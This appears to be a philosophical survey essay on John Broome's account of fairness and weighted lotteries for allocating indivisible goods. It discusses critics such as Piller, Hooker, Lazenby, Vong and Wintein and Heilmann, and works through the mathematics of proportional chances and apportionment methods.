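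Chances also seem to be worth nothing once they have failed. If you had lost a fair toss for rescue and the authorities offered to annul it and hold another with worse odds, you would accept immediately. Strictly, the annulment would mean that you never had a 50 per cent chance of rescue, since the first toss would not have settled anything, but you would hardly complain about that.

These cases are convincing evidence against the idea that a chance is a small portion of the good. According to Piller, the political theorist Peter Stone also rejects this idea. In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), Stone holds that lotteries are useful for keeping bad reasons out of a decision, because they settle it "on the basis of no reasons" (quoted by Henning). Both Stone and Henning think they disagree with Broome.

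### What Broome meant

Piller replies that they have misunderstood Broome, who never thought that equal chances amount to an equal distribution of the good. According to Broome, when there is one kidney and two equal claims, the good is distributed equally only if neither patient gets the kidney. On Piller's reading, the hospital can treat the patients equally or unequally both in who gets the kidney and in how it chooses between them. A coin toss treats them equally in how the choice is made but not in who gets the kidney, so it partly meets the requirement of fairness. This argument doesn't depend on whether a chance is worth having for its own sake.

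Broome's words support both readings. His 1984 paper on random selection clearly fits Piller's, since it says a lottery is less than perfectly fair "because the treatment is not perfectly equal" (p. 46, quoted by Piller), not because some people go without the good. But in "Fairness" he wrote that each person can be given "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", and that a lottery contributes to fairness only if a chance "counts as a surrogate satisfaction of her claim" (p. 119 of the reprint). Piller thinks the first use of "surrogate satisfaction" is about satisfying the demands of fairness, while the second means that chances are relevant to whether people with equal claims have been treated equally.

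This is rather strained, because in the first passage it is the people who receive the surrogate satisfaction, and in the second Broome explicitly connects it with the person's claim. Stone and Henning had reason to read him as they did. But he can't have held the whole fair-share view. If equal chances divided the kidney equally, a lottery would be perfectly fair, and Broome insists that it is only second best.

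Even if Piller's reading fits "Fairness" less well, it gives Broome a better argument. Piller says that giving people chances is a relevant way of treating them, but he does not explain why. He needs to, because some ways of treating people equally are irrelevant. A hospital that sent both patients equally kind letters would not make its allocation of the kidney fairer. One possible explanation is that a claim is a duty to give a person the good, and her chance depends on how far the hospital's way of choosing allows for her getting it, which a kind letter does not affect. This explanation does not require the loser to have gained anything from her chance.

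Henning would say that impartiality is enough, and that it does not require a lottery. A rescuer may pick the person in the brightest shirt, for example, provided that the colour only prompts the choice and the rescuer does not treat it as a reason. He also does not think the risk of hidden prejudice in picking justifies requiring a lottery. Prejudice could equally affect the earlier judgement that two people have equal claims, so anyone who trusts that judgement should trust the rescuer to pick.

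But one of Henning's own examples suggests that impartiality is not enough. You toss a coin that everybody reasonably believes to be fair, but just before you save the winner, scientists discover that the coin was heavily biased and the loser never really had a chance. Henning uses this case against people who value lotteries only for their impartiality. Your choice was impartial, yet many supporters of lotteries will think that the loser has a complaint. If they are right, the complaint must be that the loser had no real chance, and Broome's account needs the chance itself to matter in this way.

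### Real chances and ignorance

The biased coin shows that believing a lottery is fair does not give anyone a chance. In *Good Reasons for Losers*, Spiekermann distinguishes epistemic probability, which depends on the evidence someone has, from objective chance, which he defines as depending on the widest evidence that is or could be available. Before a good toss, the objective chance of heads is one half. Once the coin has landed under a cup, the objective chance is 0 or 1, because anyone could lift the cup and look, but a person who can't see the coin should still give heads an epistemic probability of one half.

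Some selection rules give people equal epistemic probabilities but unequal objective chances. One example in the literature is to give the good to whoever has the larger pancreas. Broome says a candidate has a complaint if her winning was "never on the cards" (p. 98 of the journal version, quoted by Spiekermann), and the person with the smaller pancreas could make this complaint.

Spiekermann thinks we owe losers a good reason to accept the result, and that the best reason includes the true statement that they could easily have won. He imagines two fifty-year-olds competing for a good that goes to whichever had the lower number in a university admissions lottery many years before. The original draw gave them equal chances, and everyone has forgotten the numbers. But with a lower number the loser would have studied in another city, met different partners and become quite a different person,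 so it means little to tell him that *he* could easily have won. A rule based on the date of conception is worse. A child conceived on another day would almost certainly have had different genes, and Spiekermann assumes that it would have been someone else. If so, the loser could not have won at all.

If the hospital tosses a coin now, the loser can easily imagine himself as the winner with the rest of his life unchanged. Elster argued that the stage at which the random event occurs does not matter for fairness. Spiekermann accepts that the old admissions numbers treat both people fairly, but he thinks they give the loser a weaker reason to accept the result. His account therefore adds to the case for a fresh draw but does not show that fairness requires one.

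Even a fresh toss may not give everyone a chance. If determinism is true, the past settles how every coin will land. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, hold that every objective chance in such a world is 0 or 1. If they are right, nobody who loses a lottery in that world ever had a chance of winning, whether the hospital tossed a coin or used software that follows fixed rules.

Johann Frick thinks nothing important depends on whether a lottery is truly random. He argues that nobody would have a self-interested reason to refuse to swap a ticket in such a lottery for a scratch card with the same odds plus a little cash. Spiekermann replies that people may reasonably care about the process as well as the prize, and that a scratch card's buyer could easily have picked another card. Frick may well be right about what the two tickets are worth to their owner, but on Piller's reading, Broome's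 argument does not depend on what a chance is worth to the person who has it.

Spiekermann's main answer is that there can be chances even if determinism is true. To predict a coin that is thrown high and allowed to bounce, you would need infinitely precise information about the coin, the throw, the air and the floor. A being that knew the state of every particle could make the prediction, but no human could, even with the best instruments. So for people who have to allocate a kidney, the outcome is a matter of chance. Anyone who rejects this can still say that lotteries are impartial, but will struggle to explain what is wrong with an unnoticed bias in the coin.

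This answer is good enough for Broome, although it makes chance more like ignorance than one might expect. The outcome of a chance process is one that nobody could find out beforehand, not just one that nobody happens to know. Under the pancreas rule, a scan done before the hospital chose the rule could have shown that Tom would lose. No test could show this before a proper coin toss, so a hospital that tosses a coin has not adopted a procedure that it could have known would exclude him.

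### Putting the outcome first

Giving someone a chance may count as fair treatment but not matter very much. Broome thinks we should weigh the fairness of giving people chances against the fairness of the outcome. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that this is a mistake because fairness in chances is "lexically posterior" to fairness in outcome, meaning that it matters only when the possible outcomes are equally fair.

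On Lazenby's view, a weighted lottery would never be the fairest way to allocate a single good. If two people have claims of 100 and 99, it is slightly fairer in outcome for the first to get the good, and on this view no lottery could make up for the risk of giving it to the second. A lottery would be fairest only if the strongest claims were exactly equal, and then the odds would be equal too.

Lazenby supports this with a thought experiment from the political philosopher Brian Barry, described in *The Fairness of Lotteries* (Veldhuijzen 2022). In a country with a rigid caste system, nurses take all the newborn babies from their parents and reassign them at random, so every baby has an equal chance of growing up in the highest caste. Lazenby compares this country with another that has slightly less inequality but no swapping, and he judges the second fairer. If he is right, even complete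 equality of chances cannot make up for a small loss of fairness in outcome.

Veldhuijzen replies that birth is already a lottery, so swapping the babies adds little. Walden, in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, argues similarly about rescue cases that if fairness recommends tossing a coin, it equally recommends treating the parties' initial positions as the result of a lottery. But Veldhuijzen's reply fits poorly with the idea that the loser must have been able to win. If a child with different genes would have been a different child, no baby could have been born to other parents, and only swapping gives babies a chance of belonging to a higher caste.

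A better reply is that the case is a poor test of how much chances matter. Taking every child from its parents is so terrible that it is hard to judge the fairness of the swapping separately. Lazenby also accepts that chances contribute something to fairness, so he should think that swapping makes the country fairer than an equally unequal country without it. Someone who finds nothing fairer about the swapping disagrees with this, and her reaction is no evidence about how to rank two things that both matter.

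Lazenby also points out that when two people join a queue at almost the same moment, we think it fairer to serve the one who was first than to toss a coin. Veldhuijzen answers that queues usually exist to set the order of service when there is enough for everybody. The second customer at a bakery waits a minute longer for her bread, but when kidneys are scarce, the second patient in line may never get one. This seems right, and it makes queues a weak guide to fairness when goods are scarce.

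The strongest objection to Lazenby is Broome's point that when claims are nearly equal, a slight difference in strength should not deprive the weaker claimant of any chance. Piller adds that a lottery between such claims risks little, because satisfying the slightly weaker claim is only slightly less fair. Lazenby must say that even the smallest difference in the fairness of the outcome is decisive.

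He suggests that some differences, such as one extra day of life, may be too small to make one claim stronger than another, but he admits that this covers only some cases. He also suggests that a lottery between nearly equal claims appeals to us because it is almost the fairest option. If he were right, this might explain the intuition, but it would not give us a reason to reject it.

### When more people arrive after the draw

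Lazenby thinks chances can have lasting importance. If one person has already had a chance and lost, he takes this as a reason, other things being equal, to give the next chance to someone else. This leaves it unclear what to do if the situation changes after the draw but before the good is handed over.

In *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, Vong (2015) criticises Broome's account using cases such as Stormy Seas, in which sailors A and B fall overboard from a ship with only one buoy. The captain holds a fair draw, which B wins. Before the captain can throw the buoy, C and D fall in too. According to Vong, Broome's account requires a new draw between B, C and D, with equal chances, and excludes A because his chance in the first draw has already given his claim surrogate satisfaction.

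A and B each had to win an even draw and then a draw among three, so each had an overall chance of ½ × ⅓, or one-sixth. C and D each had a one-third chance of being saved, twice as high, because they fell in later, which is plainly irrelevant.

Vong avoids this by distinguishing a procedural claim, which is a claim to a fair chance, from a benefit claim, which is a claim to the good itself. A fair draw satisfies the procedural claim, but a person who loses the draw still has a benefit claim. When C and D fall in, the first draw is no longer a fair procedure for everyone who needs the buoy, so the captain should ignore the result and hold a new draw that gives each of the four a one-quarter chance.

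Vong is surely right that losing a draw does not remove the claim to be saved. If the captain found another buoy, he could not justify leaving A in the water by saying that A had already had his chance. This also counts against the idea that a chance takes the place of the good, at least if the chance is supposed to settle the claim.

Broome objected that Vong's solution ignores B's win in the first draw. A could lose to B and then get the buoy in the second draw. If more sailors kept falling in, B could win every draw except the last and still drown. Broome suggested adjusting the odds of the second draw to account for the first. Le Blevennec (2023) defends this suggestion in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* and works out the odds. B receives the chance he would have had in a new draw among all four, plus the chance A would have had.

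| Sailor | Second draw, Broome's account as Vong describes it | Second draw, Vong | Second draw, Le Blevennec | Overall chance, Le Blevennec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| D | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If B wins again and a fifth sailor falls in, B has a four-fifths chance in the third draw and the new sailor has one-fifth. Everyone's overall chance is then one-fifth.

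The same method works for unequal claims. Write *S* for the total strength of the claims in the first draw and *T* for the total strength of the new claims. The winner of the first draw should have a chance of *S*/(*S* + *T*) in the second. Someone whose original claim had strength *s* then has an overall chance of

(*s*/*S*) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) = *s*/(*S* + *T*),

which is the chance Broome's formula would have given her if everyone had been there from the start. Suppose a third patient with a claim of strength 1 arrives after the draw between Ann and Bryant but before the transplant. Whoever won should have a three-quarters chance in the new draw, and the third patient should have one-quarter. Overall, Ann has a chance of one-half and Bryant has one-quarter.

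Vong rejected Broome's suggestion because he denied that winning gives B any special claim in a later draw. In his example, B wins a defective buoy that would save him but cause him a lot of stress. The captain then finds a normal buoy, throws it to B and gives the defective one to A. Vong thinks it would be absurd for B to complain that he did not get the buoy he won. Le Blevennec replies that B may have a reason to complain, but that his good luck outweighs it. If B had won the normal buoy and the captain had given it to A, leaving B with the defective one, B could reasonably have asked why. She accepts the awkward implication that B has some claim to a red buoy he won even if the captain throws him an equally good blue one.

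Broome's suggestion does not need this implication. When C and D fall in, there is reason to let them compete for the buoy on equal terms with A and B, but no reason to let A compete with B again, since their draw was fair. The adjusted draw does this whether or not B has a claim to any particular buoy.

The method is less convincing if A drowns after losing the first draw but before C and D fall in. Le Blevennec says that B should still receive A's chances, so that B has a one-half chance and C and D have one-quarter each. But if A had drowned before the first draw was complete, she would give B, C and D one-third each. C's chance therefore depends on whether A died just before or just after a draw in which C took no part. The timing of A's death seems no more relevant to C's claim than when C fell into the water.

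## Claims of very unequal strength

Broome's formula gives everyone with a claim to a good some chance of getting it, however weak the claim. This is the formula's main attraction when two claims are nearly equal, but it looks more like a defect when one is far stronger than the other.

### A life against a finger

Hooker imagines a single dose of medicine that loses its effect if divided. Without it, Nora will die and Paul will lose his little finger. Hooker supposes that an average life is about a thousand times as important as a little finger, and asks whether a lottery should decide who gets the dose, with 999 chances in 1,000 for Nora and one for Paul. He finds this "highly implausible". Nora's claim is so much stronger that he can't see how it could be right to take any risk of Paul getting the dose. He writes, "Letting the stronger claim win seems completely fair" (quoted by Piller).

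The risk in one such lottery is small, but a health service that held a thousand of them should expect about one patient to die so that another could keep a finger, and nobody would want to run a health service that way. Vong, who defends lotteries in many other cases, thinks it would be absurd to hold one when a single dose can either prevent a premature death or stop a mild headache. He adds that people disagree about how much stronger a claim must be before a lottery becomes absurd.

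Broome can agree that Nora should get the dose, since the good of saving her life could outweigh any unfairness to Paul. Hooker objects that there is no unfairness to outweigh. Intuition is not much help in settling this. If the unfairness to Paul is a thousandth as serious as the one Nora would suffer in his place, "completely fair" and "very nearly fair" will feel the same. Piller takes up an easier question, whether the lottery would be fairer than giving Nora the dose.

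### Equal benefits and unequal work

Piller thinks Hooker chose a poor example, because the dose would do far more good for Nora than for Paul. People who want her to have it may be responding to the general good and mistaking that response for a judgement about fairness. A better test would give both people the same benefit and let their claims differ for some other reason.

Piller returns to his two colleagues, one of whom can go home early. Suppose Lena put in nine hours and Omar one. The time off is worth the same to both, but Lena has a much stronger claim to it. Piller says he would feel uneasy if a weighted lottery sent Omar home. If there had to be a lottery, he would hope that Lena won, and he attributes this hope to a concern for fairness. He therefore agrees with Hooker's verdict on very unequal claims, and the general good can't explain his agreement.

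This is a cleaner test, but it covers only claims that people earn by working, and we may have particularly firm views about rewarding hard work. A similar case about need is hard to construct, because a person with a greater need usually benefits more from having it met. Wintein and Heilmann (2018), in *Dividing the indivisible*, come close with two women who need the same kidney. Bonny lives irresponsibly, in a way that often goes with her disease, while Ann has simply been unlucky, so Ann arguably has the stronger claim. If the transplant would benefit them equally, many people would hesitate to leave Bonny without any chance. They may think her claim is only a little weaker, or doubt that her way of life weakens it at all. Either way, a lottery would not make them uneasy in the way that a lottery between Lena and Omar makes Piller uneasy.

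### Two losses of fairness

Piller argues that Broome's theory is compatible with Hooker's verdict because, when claims are unequal, fairness in how someone chooses the recipient conflicts with fairness in who gets the good.

The first case is a small difference in strength, in the ratio 51 to 49. If the employer sends Lena home without a lottery, Omar's chance falls from 49 per cent to zero. A weighted lottery avoids this loss but carries a 49 per cent risk that Omar wins with the weaker claim. Because the claims are almost equal, that result would be only slightly less fair than Lena winning. Piller reports that Broome considers the loss of the chance more unfair than the risk, and Piller agrees.

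When the claims stand at 90 to 10, sending Lena home reduces Omar's chance from 10 per cent to zero. A lottery carries a 10 per cent risk that Omar gets the time off although Lena has worked nine times as hard, which Piller thinks would be seriously unfair. The weaker claim is less likely to win than at 51 to 49, but Piller says the greater unfairness makes up for that. He judges this risk to be worse than Omar's loss of his chance, so he thinks it is fairer to send Lena home without a lottery.

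On this reading, a weighted lottery always treats people fairly in one respect, since their chances match their claims. As the claims diverge, it becomes more unfair in another respect, and it is the fairest choice overall only when the claims are similar in strength. This fits Broome's condition that the claims be roughly equal. Piller thinks Hooker goes wrong by treating claims like other reasons. When we weigh ordinary reasons, we follow the stronger ones however small the margin, so anyone who treats claims this way will reject a lottery when the claims stand at 51 to 49 as firmly as when they stand at 999 to 1.

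In *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, van Gils (2019) objects that Piller allows weaker claims to be overridden, which Broome forbids. Broome wrote that weaker claims "must not simply be overridden by stronger ones" (p. 117 of the reprint). Van Gils knows that Broome limits lotteries to roughly equal claims, but argues that the theory extends naturally to unequal claims, where fairness is at least as important.

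The objection has some force, because when the employer sends Lena home, Omar's claim makes no difference to what happens to him or to what might have happened. Broome makes the same complaint against experts who weigh claims. But Piller does not deny that Omar loses something. He says the lottery would risk a greater loss, and Broome says we must weigh the likelihood of a less fair result against the fairness a lottery contributes. If Broome thought this weighing always favoured the lottery, it would be hard to see why he asked for claims to be roughly equal.

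### How unequal is too unequal?

Piller does not say where between 51 to 49 and 90 to 10 a lottery stops being the fairer choice. A simple model makes the question more precise, though it is only an illustration and neither Broome nor Piller uses it.

To measure how unfair an outcome is in the model, van Gils treats the good as if it were 100 divisible units and calls whatever the winner receives beyond her proportional share an "unfair surplus". If the claims stand at 90 to 10, the surplus is 10 when the stronger claim wins and 90 when the weaker one does. The lottery makes the first result nine times as likely as the second, so each contributes 9 to the expected surplus (0.9 × 10 and 0.1 × 90). At 51 to 49, each contributes 24.99. Van Gils concludes that Piller has no special reason to fear a win for the weaker claim, and that, as far as outcomes are concerned, the case for a lottery is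 stronger at 90 to 10 than at 51 to 49.

This leaves out the alternative to the lottery, which is to give the good directly to the person with the stronger claim. That also produces a surplus, of 10 when the claims are 90 to 10 and 49 when they are 51 to 49. The lottery's total expected surplus is 18 in the first case, 8 more than the direct award, and 49.98 in the second, only 0.98 more. So by van Gils's own measure, the lottery compares worse with the direct award when the claims are far apart, as Piller thought, and the difference is about eight times as large.

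To generalise, let the strengths of the two claims be *s*₁ and *s*₂, with *s*₁ the larger and *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1. The weaker claim wins the lottery with probability *s*₂, and the outcome is then worse by *s*₁ − *s*₂ than if the stronger claim had won. If *w* is the importance of fairness in outcome, the lottery's expected cost, compared with the direct award, is

*w* · *s*₂ · (*s*₁ − *s*₂).

The direct award has a cost of its own, since it takes away the weaker claimant's chance of *s*₂. If *v* is the importance of fairness in chances, this cost is *v* · *s*₂. The lottery is fairer when its cost is the smaller of the two. Dividing both by *s*₂ leaves the condition

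*s*₁ − *s*₂ < *v*/*w*.

| Strengths | Cost of denying the chance | Lottery's expected cost | Lottery is fairer if *v*/*w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 0.49*v* | 0.0098*w* | 0.02 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.1*v* | 0.08*w* | 0.8 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.001*v* | 0.000998*w* | 0.998 |

Piller's two judgements fit any value of *v*/*w* between 0.02 and 0.8. At one-half, for example, a lottery is fairer until the claims reach 75 to 25. Lazenby, who puts fairness in outcome first, in effect sets *v*/*w* at zero, so any difference between the claims rules out a lottery. Someone who sets it at 1 or more will favour a lottery at every ratio, including Hooker's. Broome's principle that claims require proportional satisfaction doesn't determine this value. Piller makes much the same point when he writes that the answer "comes from outside Broome's theory".

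Piller stresses, correctly, that reducing a very small chance to zero sacrifices only a little fairness. But the algebra shows that this does not strengthen the case against the lottery. The weaker claimant's small chance also makes the bad outcome unlikely, and the two effects cancel, which is why *s*₂ drops out of the condition. The case against the lottery at 90 to 10 depends on how unfair it would be for the weaker claim to win.

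In Hooker's case both losses are tiny, about a thousandth of *v* and of *w*. Even if the lottery is less fair, the difference is very small and hardly explains why the lottery seems so outrageous. The one-in-a-thousand risk to Nora's life explains the outrage more easily, but the model leaves that risk out because it belongs to the general good. Piller's suspicion about the example therefore seems right.

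### Other ways of counting the losses

The condition depends on how we measure each loss. Piller describes the 90 to 10 case by saying that one person has worked nine times as hard, which suggests that the ratio between the claims matters more than the difference. Suppose, then, that a win for the weaker claim makes the outcome worse by *s*₁/*s*₂ − 1. The lottery's expected loss becomes *w*(*s*₁ − *s*₂), and the lottery is fairer only when *s*₁/*s*₂ is below 1 + *v*/*w*. This requires *v*/*w* to exceed about 0.04 at 51 to 49, 8 at 90 to 10, and 998 in Hooker's case. With this measure, sufficiently unequal claims make a lottery less fair whatever the value of *v*/*w*.

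Van Gils argues the opposite, that a weighted lottery is always fairer than a direct award once someone must get the good. He distinguishes four ways to measure the unfairness of taking away a chance. The simplest counts the percentage points the weaker claimant loses, as *v* · *s*₂ does. Another adds the points the stronger claimant gains, which doubles the measured unfairness and so doubles the threshold. The other two measure the loss against the chance the weaker claimant should have had, and against the ideal distribution of chances as a whole.

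If we measure the loss as a proportion of the chance the claimant should have had, anyone whose chance falls to zero suffers the same loss, *v*, whether that chance was 49 per cent or one in a thousand. The lottery is then fairer when *s*₂(*s*₁ − *s*₂) is below *v*/*w*. The left-hand side reaches its maximum of one-eighth at 75 to 25, so if *v*/*w* is above one-eighth the lottery is fairer at every ratio. But smaller values give strange results. If *v*/*w* is 0.1, the direct award is fairer between about 64 to 36 and 86 to 14, while the lottery is fairer when the claims are either closer in strength or further apart. Few people who rejected a lottery at 80 to 20 would favour one at 999 to 1. It is also hard to believe that Paul, who loses one chance in a thousand, suffers as great a loss as someone who loses an almost even chance.

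Economics offers another argument for holding a lottery however unequal the claims are. Segal (2004), in *Fair Bias*, asked what a society would have to maximise in order to choose Broome's proportional chances. He took the strength of a claim to be the utility its holder would get from the good, and assumed that people who go without get none. If the two utilities are *u* and *t*, and the first person gets the good with probability *p*, society should maximise

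√(*pu*) + √((1 − *p*)*t*).

The best *p* is *u*/(*u* + *t*), which is Broome's formula, and Segal proves that no other way of combining people's utilities always gives this result. The square root gives more weight to a gain for someone who expects little than to an equal gain for someone who expects a lot. Its curve is infinitely steep at zero, so it is always worth giving the weaker claimant some chance. This is a mathematical version of Broome's statement that weaker claims require some satisfaction.

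Segal's function also shows how quickly the advantage of a lottery shrinks as the claims become more unequal. With the best chances, a lottery has a value of √(*u* + *t*), while a direct award to the stronger claimant has a value of √*u*. The lottery is therefore better by 40 per cent at 51 to 49, by about 5 per cent at 90 to 10, and by only 0.05 per cent at 999 to 1. But it is always better, and since the function is meant to balance justice against efficiency, it implies that we should hold the lottery between Nora and Paul. That is much harder to accept than the claim that a lottery would be slightly fairer. Segal acknowledges that Broome disagrees with some of his conclusions.

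One of Segal's examples does make proportional chances look less generous to weak claims. A single dose has a one-half chance of saving one patient and a one-quarter chance of saving another, so Segal gives them a two-thirds and a one-third chance of receiving it. Their chances of survival are then one-third and one-twelfth. The first patient's claim is twice as strong, but her chance of survival is four times as high, because she is both more likely to get the dose and more likely to benefit from it. By the same reasoning, the lottery in Hooker's case would give Nora an expected benefit about a million times as large as Paul's. Hooker would reply that giving Paul a chance still imposes too great a risk on Nora, and this seems right when a life is at stake.

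### Dividing goods like seats in a parliament

If Piller is right, Hooker has not refuted Broome, but Broome's theory doesn't determine what fairness requires of the doctor with one dose. Wintein and Heilmann use this to pose a dilemma for theories that rely on weighted lotteries. Such a theory either recommends a weighted lottery in cases like Hooker's, which they find unacceptable, or doesn't cover those cases. They make the same criticism of Curtis's theory, which leaves out the strength of claims and so doesn't cover Nora and Paul as it stands. If it is extended in the way they consider natural, by multiplying amounts by strengths, it recommends the lottery at 999 to 1.

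The other side of the dilemma concerns theories that avoid weighted lotteries. The main example is Lazenby's theory, and Wintein and Heilmann make it precise with the largest remainder method. The allocator works out everyone's proportional share, gives each person the whole units in it, and then gives any remaining units to the people with the largest fractions left over. She holds an equal-chance lottery only if those fractions tie.

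This can have peculiar results. An old man leaves six horses to Alice, six to Bob and one to Charlie, but thieves take eight of the thirteen before he dies. The heirs' shares of the remaining five are about 2.31, 2.31 and 0.38. Alice and Bob get two each, and the last horse goes to Charlie, who has the largest fraction left over. Then one of the stolen horses turns up. The shares of six horses are about 2.77, 2.77 and 0.46. Alice and Bob now get three each, and Charlie gets none because there is one more horse to share.

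Wintein and Heilmann describe two other paradoxes of this kind. When one heir takes his horse and leaves, applying the method again to the remaining heirs and horses can change how many horses each heir gets. And when two people reduce their claims, one of them can gain a horse at the expense of a third person whose claim is unchanged. All three paradoxes are familiar from the history of the United States House of Representatives, where the Constitution requires states' seats to be proportional to their populations but no state can have a fraction of a seat. Apportionment theory is the study of methods for solving this problem.

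They take Webster's method from that theory. It is named after the American statesman Daniel Webster. The allocator divides every claim by the same number, called the divisor, and rounds each result to the nearest whole number. If the rounded numbers add up to more than the supply, she tries a larger divisor, and if less, a smaller one. She may round a result exactly halfway between two whole numbers up or down, and if this leaves several possible allocations, she chooses one by a lottery with equal chances.

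In one of their examples, Jones has four computers but has promised nine to Smith, eight to Brown and three to Clark. He promised twenty in all, so the natural divisor to start with is 20/4 = 5. Dividing each promise by 5 gives 1.8, 1.6 and 0.6, which round to 2, 2 and 1, one computer too many. Dividing by 5.5 instead gives about 1.64, 1.45 and 0.55, which round to 2, 1 and 1, for a total of four.

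| Method | Smith (promised 9) | Brown (promised 8) | Clark (promised 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact proportional share | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Curtis | 1, and an 80% chance of another | 1, and a 60% chance of another | a 60% chance of 1 |
| Largest remainder | 2 | 1, and a 50% chance of another | a 50% chance of 1 |
| Webster | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When claims differ in strength as well as amount, the allocator first multiplies the two together and then proceeds in the same way.

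Webster's method avoids all three paradoxes. With five horses, a divisor of 2.4 gives Alice and Bob exactly 2.5 each and Charlie about 0.42, so Alice and Bob draw lots for the fifth horse and Charlie gets none. When the sixth horse turns up, Alice and Bob get three each, and Charlie loses nothing because he had no horse before. Michel Balinski and H. Peyton Young, whose work Wintein and Heilmann draw on, proved that a method avoids all three paradoxes only if it uses a divisor in this way. Many other divisor methods round differently. One always rounds up, which favours people with small claims, and another always rounds down, which favours people with large ones. Balinski and Young found that Webster's is the only divisor method that favours neither group.

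The method works well when there are many units, because rounding then takes away only a small part of what each person is owed. With few units, it can take away much more. Jones promised Brown eight computers and Clark three, but each gets one. Under Curtis's lottery, Brown would have had a good chance of a second computer, and he could reasonably ask why he now has no such chance.

### The method with a single good

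The extreme case is a good with only one unit, such as a kidney or a single dose. For Nora and Paul, a divisor of 1,000 gives 0.999 and 0.001, which round to 1 and 0, so Nora gets the dose, as Hooker wants. With claims of 51 and 49, a divisor of 100 gives 0.51 and 0.49, which also round to 1 and 0. Whenever there is only one unit, the person with the strongest claim gets it, and the method uses a lottery only when the strongest claims are exactly equal. The largest remainder method gives the same answer, and none of the three paradoxes can arise. So Wintein and Heilmann's reasons for preferring Webster's method do not apply to the cases for which Broome proposed weighted lotteries. For those cases, Wintein and Heilmann return to Lazenby's view that even the smallest difference between claims is decisive.

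They recognise that this conflicts with the intuition that people with nearly equal claims should have nearly equal chances. In reply, they adopt Lazenby's arguments and add that a small margin often decides the outcome in practice, as in the allocation of parliamentary seats, competitive bidding and sport, where the winner gets the gold medal. The medal is no better an analogy for the kidney than Hooker's patents were, since patients have not agreed to compete. And a state that narrowly misses an extra seat in a large parliament usually keeps the seats it already has, whereas if a hospital follows Webster's method, a patient whose claim is 49 against another's 51 will die without having had any chance.

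Wintein and Heilmann admit that the method merely stipulates a lottery to break ties, and that they can't easily borrow Broome's explanation for it, because surrogate satisfaction would support weighted lotteries as well. They suggest using a procedural account, such as David Wasserman's, on which a lottery is fair because it treats equals equally. That could explain a lottery between exactly equal claims, but it does not answer Broome's point about claims that are nearly equal.

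## Which reasons are claims: what Broome leaves open

The calculations so far have taken the strengths of people's claims as given. A hospital must first decide which facts in each patient's file ground claims and which only affect the general good. Broome gives examples but no rule for deciding this, and according to Piller he relies on the understanding of claims that we already have. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, report his admission that it is not always clear which reasons are claims (p. 93 of the journal version). Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, sets the question aside because his own argument is too abstract to need an answer.

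The classification matters because only a fact that grounds a claim changes the odds of the lottery. A fact about the general good may still be important enough to override fairness, and then there is no lottery. If Ruth's malaria research matters only to the general good, it can get her the kidney outright or leave her with the same even chance as Tom, but it can't raise her chance to 60 per cent.

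### Broome's list of grounds

In his 1984 paper, Broome wrote that claims have different sources in different circumstances. He named needs, debts of gratitude, and general rights such as property rights or a right to life, and he left the list open with "or from something else" (p. 44, quoted by Piller). He added that a claim may be "the resultant of several influences". In later work he also mentions desert and contracts. Hooker, who collected these passages, notes that Broome usually stays neutral about which of these really ground claims.

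Rights fit awkwardly on the list. In "Fairness", Broome places side constraints outside fairness and suggests that justice could cover everything owed to people, with fairness as one part of it (p. 96 of the journal version). Property rights, which the 1984 list counts among the grounds of claims, would now usually be side constraints, like Tom's right to a kidney that his sister donated only for him. A right to life is harder to classify. When two patients need one kidney, it can't settle who gets it, so if it counts at all, it has to be a ground of their claims.

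Need does not always ground a claim either. In Piller's example, someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour he has helped in the past, but very few other people owe him an onion. Something has to connect the person in need with the person who has the good. In the kidney case, the connection is the health service's duty to its patients.

Broome is most firmly committed to the view that we can have a reason to benefit a person without owing her the benefit. He quotes the philosopher William Godwin, who held instead that a man has a right to anything that would do more good in his possession than elsewhere (p. 92 of the journal version). Hooker points out that if Godwin was right, we can't separate claims from the general good by asking whether anyone is owed anything. Most people would side with Broome, because they think they ought to help strangers in general but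 that no particular stranger can demand their help.

Claims could instead be defined as the reasons that should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. But then the principle that claims should be satisfied in this way would be true by definition. Hooker thinks Broome comes close to admitting this. For the principle to be substantive, we must be able to recognise claims in some other way. The only way Broome provides is to ask whether someone owes the good to the candidate, which is clear in some cases but not in others.

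### The talented soldier

Broome's test case is a mission that will probably kill whoever goes (p. 90 of the journal version). The people available are alike except that one has special talents, which make her more likely than the others to carry out the mission well but no more likely to survive it. The good to be allocated is staying behind, so her talents are a reason to give this good to somebody else.

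Broome says that all the soldiers have an equal claim to stay behind (p. 94 of the journal version). The talented soldier's colleagues have no stronger claim than she does, because nobody owes it to them to send the more talented soldier. Her talents matter only to the general good. Fairness therefore calls for a lottery with equal chances, though Broome accepts that the success of the mission may matter more.

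The example also shows why Broome doesn't count talent as a weak reason and weigh it with the rest. If the commander weighed everything together, the equal claims would cancel out and talent would decide the matter, so the talented soldier would have to go every time, however little the talent improved the mission's prospects. Giving the claims more weight would not help, since they would still cancel out.

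Hooker is not entirely persuaded. He thinks the commander has a reason to send the best soldier, but also a reason to save her for later missions by sending the least talented soldier who could do the job. Both reasons concern the general good, so neither shows that Broome has classified talent wrongly. Hooker grants that if the soldiers have equal claims to stay behind, they should at least have equal chances.

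Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, asks whether the soldiers have claims at all, since Broome doesn't explain what grounds claims or exactly what they are claims to. Need is the obvious ground, because each soldier needs to stay behind to survive. Doctors have a duty to respond to their patients' needs, but Wu is unsure that commanders have a similar duty to their subordinates.

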